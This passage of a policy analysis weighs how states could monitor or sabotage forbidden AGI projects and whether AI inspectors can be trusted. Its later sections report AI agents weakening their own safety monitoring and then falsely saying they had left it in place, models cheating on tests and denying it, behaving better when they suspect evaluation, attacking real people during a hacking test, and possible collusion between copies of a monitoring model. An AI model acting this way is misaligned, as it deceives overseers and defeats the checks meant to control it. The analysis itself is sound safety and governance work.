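If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worth launching for any prize above about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 910. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can therefore wait. The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI can't hit back, because the winner dominates it in every field. If the winner's AI is misaligned, both are ruined. Sabotage therefore has to happen before the project finishes.

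Whether anyone can stop a defector in time depends partly on what triggers the response. Hendrycks suggests acting when a rival has thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI replies in its critique of the plan that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that such a project might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, the project would take months to years. If so, the coalition with AI analysts and willing governments, which needed 76 days, would act in time, but it would be too late if the project took only weeks. AI also takes over research gradually, so a rival could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. MIRI would therefore set the trigger much earlier, when a rival makes advanced chips or gathers them in data centres, because outsiders can see those activities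 more easily.

Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Engineers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's critique describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

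Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A rival that races anyway must spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses to negotiate, its intentions are clear, and other states can consider "sober next steps". Yudkowsky complained about this kind of wording. If the rival has protected its data centres against hackers and saboteurs, the next step is presumably to fire missiles at them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection at length. It adds that a state might risk nuclear war by attacking a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the most advanced AI.

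In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of working. The numbers are guesses, but Delaney takes the idea seriously. A monitoring regime would need much better odds than a one-in-four chance of a delay that might last only six months.

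MAIM also conflicts with another part of monitoring. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but not so much that rival states could not see their work and interfere. Delaney therefore advises supporters of MAIM not to aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. But spies who can get in to corrupt a model may also be able to copy it, and their government would then have the model without a training run that others could detect.

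Founding members are less of a problem for MAIM than for a treaty, because nobody can veto a state's decision to sabotage a rival. But MAIM mainly guards against one state getting ahead of the others. Barnett and Scher note that the United States and China might stop fearing each other and still both rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. Neither would then have much reason to sabotage the other, and weaker states might be unable to stop either of them. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

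### A coalition with some states missing

It would be better if most defectors never got the chips. A member of MIRI's technical governance team argues in a post that a coalition can contain AI development without every country joining if it controls the supply of chips. That supply depends on TSMC's factories, ASML's machines, the American companies that design most AI chips, and the three Korean and American companies that dominate the market for their memory. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips, and the chips outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

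The coalition would offer other countries supervised use of its computers if they joined, and restrict their trade if they didn't. It would make it illegal for its citizens to help forbidden projects anywhere, so that researchers couldn't avoid the ban by moving abroad. It would use sabotage and force only as a last resort. Even so, according to the post, a pause without global coverage can't remove all the risk, and progress in algorithms outside the coalition might eventually cancel its advantage in chips, though this would probably take a poorly equipped state many years.

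Refusing to sell chips is the best of the proposals against a country that has few of them. The coalition acts mostly before the defector starts, so it has years to decide instead of weeks. The refusal also works to some extent against a nuclear-armed outsider, because it is much less likely to start a war than bombing a data centre.

The post uses North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suffered severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. Iran suffered repeated sabotage, including Stuxnet in 2010, and then Israeli and American airstrikes in June 2025. Scher and colleagues add the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when they were bombed, and the airstrikes on Iran came fifteen years after Stuxnet. These examples show that powerful states will attack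 a weaker state's weapons programme if they have enough time, but they give little reason to expect an attack on a nuclear power within three months.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an attack should rarely be necessary. A government would have no reason to build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill its own people. Even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. If a leader didn't understand the danger, the great powers would warn that they saw the project as a threat to their lives, and would use force if the warning failed, even at the risk of war.

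This is a fair answer if governments believe that superintelligence means death. But North Korea did build its weapons, and with superintelligence the danger comes from building it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The coalition would then depend on threats to deter a leader who already believed the AI would probably be safe.

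### If a founding member defects

The United States and China would be the most troublesome defectors because they would have kept their chips. Under the draft treaty, a member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and either hand over its chip clusters or make them unusable. A government that intended to build superintelligence would instead expel the inspectors and start training.

Suppose the defector had a million H100s in its declared data centres. Used efficiently, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. The other members would notice at once because the defector would have expelled their inspectors, so AI could not help them detect the defection sooner. If the military needed 14 days to act, the governments would have 15 days to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed great power, while the most decisive coalition in the earlier table took 45 days.

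Under the draft treaty, members agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and not to retaliate, which is meant to make this decision easier. But the defector would have just broken the rest of the treaty, so nobody could count on it to keep this promise. According to the MIRI post, the regime could also collapse if other countries had their own chips and weren't sure they could stop the defector, because they might then give up on the treaty and join the race.

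The founders could gain more time to stop a defector by reducing the number of chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could dismantle data centres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Even a slow and quarrelsome coalition could probably act within that time. Scher and colleagues nevertheless chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI. They hope that good verification and the will to enforce the treaty will make up for the shorter warning.

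Removing the chips would not be enough if the defector already had AI systems that could do AI research. Barnett and Scher warn that breakout times might then be very short even with little computing power. States might have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which would again be hard to verify.

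## Can an AI be strong enough to monitor others and still be safe to run?

If states deleted the AI systems that could do AI research, they would lose their best potential tools for finding defectors. To keep the systems for that purpose, states would have to be sure they were safe.

In item 9 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that an AI doing something pivotal must be able to kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and is safe only if its builders have designed it not to do either. He compares it to a nuclear core, which needs "actively maintained design properties" to keep it from melting down. Engineers run more than 400 power reactors, so the comparison is consistent with people running such an AI safely. But engineers learned to run reactors safely partly from accidents, and in item 3 Yudkowsky argues that a serious accident with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone.

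He doesn't apply item 9 to monitoring, but the argument could go like this. A regime might begin with an image classifier that couldn't hurt anyone. Defectors then use better AI to forge permits and disguise their power use, so the coalition replaces the classifier with a more capable AI, and the defectors improve their disguises. After several rounds, the coalition depends on an AI that could do enormous harm if its design failed, although nobody decided to take that risk. Monitoring would only have postponed the need for a powerful aligned AI.

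### Does a cleverer defector need a cleverer inspector?

This escalation continues only if the defectors' AI keeps improving, which a ban on training is supposed to prevent. While the ban works, a defector has the models that existed when the ban began, plus whatever improvements its hidden chips allow. The coalition has the same models and far more chips to run them on. The coalition falls behind only if defectors carry out forbidden training undetected, in which case each undetected project makes the next one easier to hide.

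If the coalition is looking for physical traces, it may not need a better monitor even against better AI. By the earlier figures, 320 H100s draw about 500 kilowatts with cooling. A brilliant AI could suggest a good hiding place and forge the paperwork, but it couldn't eliminate the heat. It also couldn't predict which addresses inspectors will draw by lot unless it had broken into their computers. Random visits therefore work about as well against a superhuman planner as against a poor one, though they take many inspectors if the project has only one or two sites.

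Better AI helps the defector most by finding training methods that need fewer chips. Until training can be done on chips that millions of people have at home, the coalition can counter this by hiring more inspectors to make more visits, and it can keep using passively safe AI. A smarter AI monitor wouldn't solve the problem.

A coalition can make up for a less clever AI by having it examine more records. Suppose a defector's hidden project leaves 20 traces, and a mediocre AI has a 10% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The project goes unnoticed 12% of the time. If the defector plans better and halves the chance to 5% per trace, the project goes unnoticed 36% of the time. But if the coalition can find 40 such traces to examine, that falls to 13%. This doesn't work if the defector can remove nearly all the traces, or if one trick hides them all.

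The coalition would have the computing power to examine more evidence. With a million H100s, it could run about 3,000 copies of a model for every copy that a defector could run on 320. The defector also has to divide its chips between training the forbidden model and running the AI that hides the training, though it could plan much of the deception beforehand. Inspectors with legal powers can also demand records from the power company, the landlord and the bank, so any forgeries have to agree with documents that the defector doesn't control.

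Reviewing code is harder to do with a weak AI. An AI has to understand a new training method to recognise it when it is disguised as ordinary software, and an AI that understands new methods could probably invent some. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in item 8, where he argues that any system able to drive red cars could also drive blue ones. The code reviewer would be a capable AI researcher, which is what the ban is meant to keep away from defectors, and anyone who stole its weights could use it to do AI research. It would also have to become more capable as the disguises improved.

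Judging or fighting a superintelligence that is already running would be harder still. Yudkowsky argues in items 28 and 31 that such a system considers options no human would think of and can choose what it shows people in order to deceive them. An AI that could reliably see through this would have to be roughly as capable as its opponent, so item 9 would fully apply to it. Christiano disagrees with much of the list, but he writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future. So a regime that relies on weak AI has to catch the project during training.

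### Checking the inspector's work

If Christiano is right that checking is much easier than producing, the coalition could use a weak inspector to catch a stronger defector, and people could supervise an AI inspector that is better at inspecting than they are.

The weak point is still the sites an AI doesn't flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites with two covert projects, suppose the AI flags 100 innocent sites and deliberately leaves out both covert ones. If inspectors visit 300 of the 9,900 unflagged sites at random, they have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the projects. For a 95% chance, they would have to visit about 7,700, so the AI would have saved them very little work.

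A cheaper check is for the coalition to hide chips in 100 warehouses and see whether the AI reports them. If it reports all 100, the inspectors can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of sites like those. This measures accidental misses well, but it measures deliberate omissions only if the AI can't tell the planted sites from the real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised a test and cut pollution only while it was running.

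Christiano and Yudkowsky would probably disagree about how much such tests are worth. Christiano thinks that people can study deceptive behaviour in advance, and that training will raise AI ability continuously rather than in a sudden leap. On this view, the coalition could replace its monitor in small steps and learn from each version before it relied on the next. Yudkowsky expects that many problems will appear only once a system is dangerous (item 13), and that fast gains in ability will break several safeguards at about the same time (item 15). If he is right, a monitor's good record is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

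### How reliable were AI agents in 2026?

Current models often suspect that people are testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. An inspectorate that tested such a model with planted sites couldn't assume that the model would behave the same way at real ones.

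But those readings don't show whether noticing the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema complains that Anthropic has hardly estimated the direction or the size of this effect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. Mentioning this barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a monitoring AI behaved like Fable 5.2 on this task, an announced test would understate its cheating about fivefold.

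An inspectorate could try to use this suspicion by making planted sites so common and realistic that an AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would have to behave well nearly all the time. However, an AI can also do harm because it thinks a real situation is a test. In July 2026, Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task while AISI was testing its hacking skills. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An inspecting AI that mistook a real data centre for an exercise might be just as careless about what it damaged.

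The inspectorate would also have to protect its own equipment. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had left them in place. An AI that maintained the meters and logs of a monitoring regime might do the same without intending to help a defector. The obvious precaution is to keep AI agents away from the equipment that records what they do, and to check their work without relying on their own accounts.

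Two cases don't show how often this happens, and OpenAI found both. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company didn't consider them its most severe incidents. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that an agent pursues its task too stubbornly, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. So the cases aren't evidence that the agents had secret aims. False denials aren't limited to OpenAI's agents, however. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that when AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

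Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by having it read the other's actions and written reasoning. AISI has tracked the properties that make this possible, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of them are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. This is a problem for a coalition that wants AI to supervise its AI inspectors or judge what a defector's agents are doing, but it doesn't affect whether a classifier can recognise a cooling tower.

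AI has also done some useful inspecting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through 481 million records of its models' work for cases of unauthorised access to other people's computers. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 400 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

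Anthropic missed one of the four at first. Its earlier search covered about 141,000 records and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, but the agent overlooked a whole set. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator. An inspectorate could make the same mistake if it let an AI decide which buildings or companies to examine. Anthropic was also searching its own files, which nobody had falsified, so its success is weak evidence of how well AI would do against a defector.

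### Many agents and no one in charge

A regime that examined millions of records would use many AI agents at once. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

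The teams usually gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so a model's ability did not predict the size of its gap. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished system was safe, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job.

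In an inspectorate, each agent could examine its own records properly while none asked whether the scattered clues came from the same hidden data centre. Adding reviewers might not help. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that no form of mutual review reliably closed the safety gap, even when they told the reviewers to look for safety problems. They reliably closed it by making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

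The study is a reason to test the whole inspectorate, because a model that works well alone may not work well in a team. But the study didn't test inspection, its agents had no opponent or conflicting goals, and every team consisted of copies of a single Anthropic model. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many hidden sites a team would miss, or to judge whether a mixed team would do better.

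### Shared flaws, shared aims and the remedies

Using a second AI to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of hidden sites, and inspectors visit a site if either AI flags it. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of hidden sites escape both. If the second AI misses half of the sites that the first one missed, 5% escape. If they are copies of one model with the same evidence and instructions, close to 10% may escape, almost as many as with one AI.

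The usual suggestion is to buy the two AIs from different developers. That should help with flaws peculiar to one company's training, but some flaws are common to the whole industry. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other providers, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. An American and a Chinese model might not be very different either. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them almost as often as American models do. Developers who train their models on each other's outputs may copy the flaws along with the abilities. None of this measures how often two models would overlook the same hidden site, which an inspectorate would need to know.

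Shared aims would be worse than shared mistakes. A defector might be running the same downloaded model that the coalition uses for inspection. If that model had a hidden preference for more AI to be built, the coalition's copy might not report the defector's site. The two copies wouldn't have to communicate, since each could guess what the other would do.

Yudkowsky argues in item 35 that different aims don't guarantee safety either. In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs of one that secretly wants staples. The checker lets a dangerous design through because the designer has committed itself to sharing the universe with any checker that does this. The checker has to verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, which Yudkowsky thinks is beyond a human-level intelligence. So his objection applies to superhuman monitors, and doesn't rule out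 having rival AIs of roughly human ability check each other.

Another remedy is to give each AI a narrow task. This works best if the AI's abilities are narrow too. A classifier trained only to sort satellite images can't do much else, whereas a general model told to sort them still has all its other abilities. Narrow tasks also make diffusion of responsibility more likely. Srinivasan and colleagues solved that problem by giving one agent authority over everything, but an inspectorate that did the same would give a single AI the wide access that narrow tasks were meant to avoid. It could give the job to a person instead, but the work would go more slowly.

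People could also check the AI's reports before anyone acts on them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, treats a flag only as a sign that an agent's actions need review. It warns that the monitor can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions. But the person has to look at the evidence, not just the AI's explanation. An inspector who visits a flagged warehouse is harder to fool than someone who only reads the AI's report. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating, peralice read what the model had written and at first suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

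A coalition could avoid much of this trouble by using AI only to examine physical evidence and leaving the rest to people. It would then have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch forbidden research on small computers, because an AI that could recognise such research in disguised code might no longer be passively safe.

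## Can many gradual measures keep cautious developers ahead?

A regime that uses only weak AI will miss some forbidden projects. How much that matters depends on what a missed project can do once it succeeds. Yudkowsky expects it to destroy the world, so somebody has to stop every forbidden project. His critics expect that when a dangerous AI appears, there will already be many safe ones with more chips, more money and a head start. Many ordinary measures could then keep the risk low, even if none of them eliminated it.

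### Christiano's case against looking for one act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can reduce the danger by doing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up the "free energy" that could otherwise fuel a rogue AI's explosive growth. Together, these measures could have a large effect even if none is decisive.

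Christiano expects AIs to generate ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can do that, he thinks they will greatly speed up alignment research too. But they will also speed up everything else. Suppose that without AI's help, alignment would take ten more years and dangerous AI would take five. If AI doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in two and a half years and alignment in five, which is still too late. For alignment to come first in this example, AI would have to speed it up more than twice as much as it speeds up the rest. One reviewer of Christiano's post thought AI might instead speed up alignment less than ordinary AI research, because success may be much easier to define precisely in ordinary research, which would make it easier to produce training data.

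Demonstrations of danger would mainly affect governments. If the evidence frightened reluctant governments, the coalition could regain the time it lost to their hesitation in the earlier example.

Christiano doesn't define free energy, but he seems to mean the opportunities that an AI could use to grow after escaping its developer's control. Such an AI needs computers to run on, money to rent them, and weaknesses to exploit. If it is the first capable AI in the world, it can earn a skilled worker's wage online and break into badly defended data centres. But if millions of safe AIs already sell the same work, the wage falls towards the cost of running an AI, and if they have spent a year repairing software, fewer data centres are open to attack. The rogue AI then has to grow more slowly, which gives people longer to notice it.

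None of this depends on optimism about politics. Christiano agrees that "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy, and that governments have often failed to coordinate on similar policies when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence. He still gives strict government limits a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

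### Processes and defensive deployment

Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of a large change. His AI immune system illustrates this. He thinks a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece, without changing the whole world at once. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination this requires.

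Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield, where a single mine could endanger all the racers. Cautious developers have to move slowly enough not to cause a disaster and fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them. When they are confident that a system is safe, they should deploy it urgently and widely. People who trust the system give it more money and chips, and the developers use it to help build a stronger successor that is also safe. Karnofsky calls this defensive deployment. The cautious developers need to stay ahead as a group, so no single company has to keep the lead.

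Monitoring is one of the measures in his plan. He imagines that companies will promise not to deploy systems that fail a safety test, newcomers will feel pressure to do the same, and governments will eventually turn the promises into regulations and treaties. He writes that reliable monitoring could neutralize the threat, and that partial monitoring could delay it. Safe AIs that patch security holes and compete with rogue AIs would counter some of the projects that monitoring missed.

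Karnofsky is nervous even if making an AI safe takes only 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip it. They won't necessarily lose customers. Training can remove the misbehaviour that people notice and leave an AI that behaves well only while people could stop it, and that AI may still sell well. A cautious developer that mistook it for a safe one and deployed it everywhere would make the disaster worse.

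### Why a lead might last

Item 4 of Yudkowsky's list suggests that any lead is temporary, because the price of a given ability keeps falling. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) agree that the price falls, but point out that the same improvements also help the leader. Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017, but only $5 by 2021. Such improvements have what they call an access effect, which lets people with less money train the same model, and a performance effect, which gives anyone who still spends $1,000 a better one. If everyone receives the improvements and nobody changes their budget, the biggest spender still reaches each new ability first, including the dangerous ones.

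The earlier formula for delay also gives the length of the lead. If cautious developers can do training runs 99 times larger than a defector's, and both use equally good methods, the defector reaches any given level of capability ln(99)/ln(k) years after them. That is about 4 years at k = 3 and 2 years at k = 10, and the lead stays constant as long as both sides keep scaling up at the same rate. Actual leads over open models are shorter, but the developers of those models have far more than 1/99 of the leaders' computing power and can train on the leaders' outputs.

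Leaders can widen the gap by spending more. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep their best methods secret and design their own chips. They lose the advantage if someone steals or publishes the trained model.

Whether cautious developers keep their lead also depends on whether performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better methods now help only those who were behind. A law can also create a ceiling, so a ban makes a lead harder to keep. Under the MIRI agreement, the coalition would stop training at 10^24 FLOP, and every later improvement in methods would help only the defectors. The coalition could still run thousands of copies of its AI for each copy the defectors run, and Pilz and colleagues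 think that having more copies would help the defence even near a ceiling. But Karnofsky expects incautious developers to end up with the more powerful systems if cautious ones stop developing AI entirely. Unless a coalition keeps developing AI and relies on that AI being safe, it has to rely on monitoring.

### Can safe AIs copy what a rogue does?

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect a lead to last. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people, divided into 99 equal groups, control the rest. If every group uses its share as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together keep 99% of the influence. Jessica Taylor had made this argument earlier, and Christiano named its assumption.

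The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, an equally well-resourced group of people has a similar strategy that works about as well. "Stealing" here means copying. If a rogue AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and pay the profits to its owner.

Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build an aligned AI as capable as the rogue. The rogue could also threaten people with a plague, which wouldn't affect it. A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't copy that threat. People also have other things to spend money on. If they devote a tenth of their resources to the long-run future, an AI that has 1% of all resources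 and devotes all of them to it would have about 9% of the influence.

Wei Dai works through a threat of this kind in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two equally strong players, A and B, each get 3 points for winning and nothing if both lose. A also gets 2 points if B wins, but B gets nothing if A wins. A moves first and can attack, pass or surrender. An attacker has a 60% chance of winning; otherwise both players lose. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

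If A passes, B will attack, because attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points to B and passing is worth only 1.5. So for A, passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, attacking 1.8, and surrendering 2. A surrenders even though B is no stronger, because B is more willing to risk ruin. The symmetry argument doesn't cover this game, since it applies only when one side's loss is always the other's gain.

The outcome depends on A not much minding if it loses. If B were an AI that would kill everyone, B's victory would be worth nothing to A. A would then attack first, even though this would carry a 40% chance of ruin for both. Neither result resembles the even split that copying would produce.

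Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a default. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. A monitoring regime is one way to do that, and is most useful against plagues and threats, where copying doesn't work. Rohin Shah agreed in a comment that people with aligned AI and 99% of the resources would probably keep those resources if they didn't fight among themselves, but wondered how the world would reach that position. He usually worries that developers will fail to align their AIs and deploy them anyway, leaving unaligned AIs with most of the resources.

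### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose that defenders have D units of resources and attackers have A. Let s be the attacker's advantage from striking first, measured as the units of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack. The defenders hold if

D/A > s.

With 99% of the resources, the defenders have a ratio of 99 to 1. The table gives the share they need for different values of s.

| Attacker's advantage (s) | Share of resources the defenders need |
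|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% |
| 10 | more than 91% |
| 99 | more than 99% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

Nobody has measured s, and it surely differs between kinds of attack. In cyber-defence it depends a great deal on timing. Suppose a widely used program has 200 serious flaws, and both sides search for them with copies of the same model. If the defenders run 99 copies for each of the attacker's, the attacker will still find about two of the flaws first, and may need only one to get in. But suppose the defenders start early and repair 63% of the remaining flaws each month. About 10 will be left after three months, and an average of half a flaw after six. The attacker's chance of finding one first is then about 1 in 200. Open models were about six months behind in cyber-attack skills in late 2026, so a head start of that length is realistic. A ratio of 99 to 1 should then be enough, if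 people install the repairs and new software doesn't bring many new flaws.

An engineered pathogen is harder to defend against, because much of the work is physical. Suppose one infects 100 people before anybody notices, and cases double every three days. If nothing slowed it, it would reach all eight billion people in about 79 days. An AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and nurses would have to inject them. Pilz and colleagues also warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed.

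The weaker model may also be easy to train. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which a single H100 chip could do in three days. Pilz and colleagues expect that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. The MIRI agreement would let anyone do a training run of that size without permission, so a regime that looks for large runs would miss it. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment might work better.

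The ratio also depends heavily on whether the defenders' AIs are aligned. If 10% of the resources that people think they control are actually controlled by unaligned AIs, the ratio drops from 99 to 1 to about 8 to 1. That is a bigger drop than if the outside attackers' resources had grown tenfold. If the defenders all run copies of one model, all of their AIs may be unaligned, rather than a tenth.

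Defensive deployment raises the defenders' resources, D, and monitoring lowers the attackers' resources, A. Let s be the ratio of D to A that defenders need to hold off attacks. If defenders start with 99% of all resources and s is 10, they have more than enough, and monitoring can miss a fair amount. If s is 1,000, monitoring has to remove about nine-tenths of the attackers' resources. The alternative is to make attacks less effective, which lowers s.

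### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort into lowering s. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm when they do. They recommend early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, help for software developers who want to use AI for defence, and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures would be useful however AI develops.

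Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Their reasons are close to Yudkowsky's in item 4, and they add that governments would need ever more draconian measures as training got cheaper. They conclude that governments should prepare for powerful AI to spread, while Yudkowsky concludes from much the same facts that restraint alone can't save anyone.

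They also think restriction makes the world brittle. If only a few models exist, one flaw can affect every product built on them, much as computer worms once spread widely because most computers ran Microsoft Windows. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also have few defences left if someone leaked a model.

This is a good argument for adding defences to a monitoring regime. It supports replacing the regime only if they are right that people can stay in control of advanced AI without drastic policies. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, but concede that some of their measures, such as promoting competition and releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously for now and change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But releasing open models would be hard to reverse,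 because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whatever works against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials, will also work against bioterrorists who use AI. They are probably right about which kinds of defence will work, but that doesn't show that we have enough of them now. They themselves cite the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics.

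### More steps and less time

Bensinger, who suggested the emulated watchers, objects that spreading a plan to prevent catastrophe over many institutions makes it slower and harder to judge. He expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless someone intervenes, and he expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. He would welcome slower progress across the field today, but once a careful project is building and aligning its AGI, he thinks any unnecessary step is close to suicidal because it uses up the project's lead and adds pressure to cut corners on safety. Extra layers in the plan also make it harder to see which part is supposed to save the world and whether it would work.

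Bensinger draws a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

His objection is strongest against a plan like monitoring, where every step has to succeed. Christiano's measures are more like separate chances to succeed. If ten independent measures each had a 20% chance of being enough alone, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was enough. Institutions can also work on several measures at once, so adding one needn't delay the others.

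The gradual measures wouldn't really be independent of each other. Alignment research, cyber-defence and the safe AIs that compete with rogues would all suffer if alignment turned out to be much harder than it looked, and all would fail if a defector's AI improved faster than anyone could respond.

### Gradual or sudden progress

The main underlying disagreement is about how fast AI improves near the human level. Christiano expects AIs to get better at improving themselves gradually. He thinks that before anyone has an AI that can design nanotechnology, people will have seen AIs do things that are only slightly less impressive. Defenders would then meet each danger first in a mild form, and a one-year lead would stay at about one year.

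Bensinger expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly, for reasons specific to AGI. An invention goes from not working to working all at once, and general reasoning, once it works, applies nearly everywhere. The human brain evolved to cope with physical surroundings and has no special equipment for chemistry, yet it can do chemistry, physics and biology. He thinks the same will happen with AI, leaving little time for a slow process.

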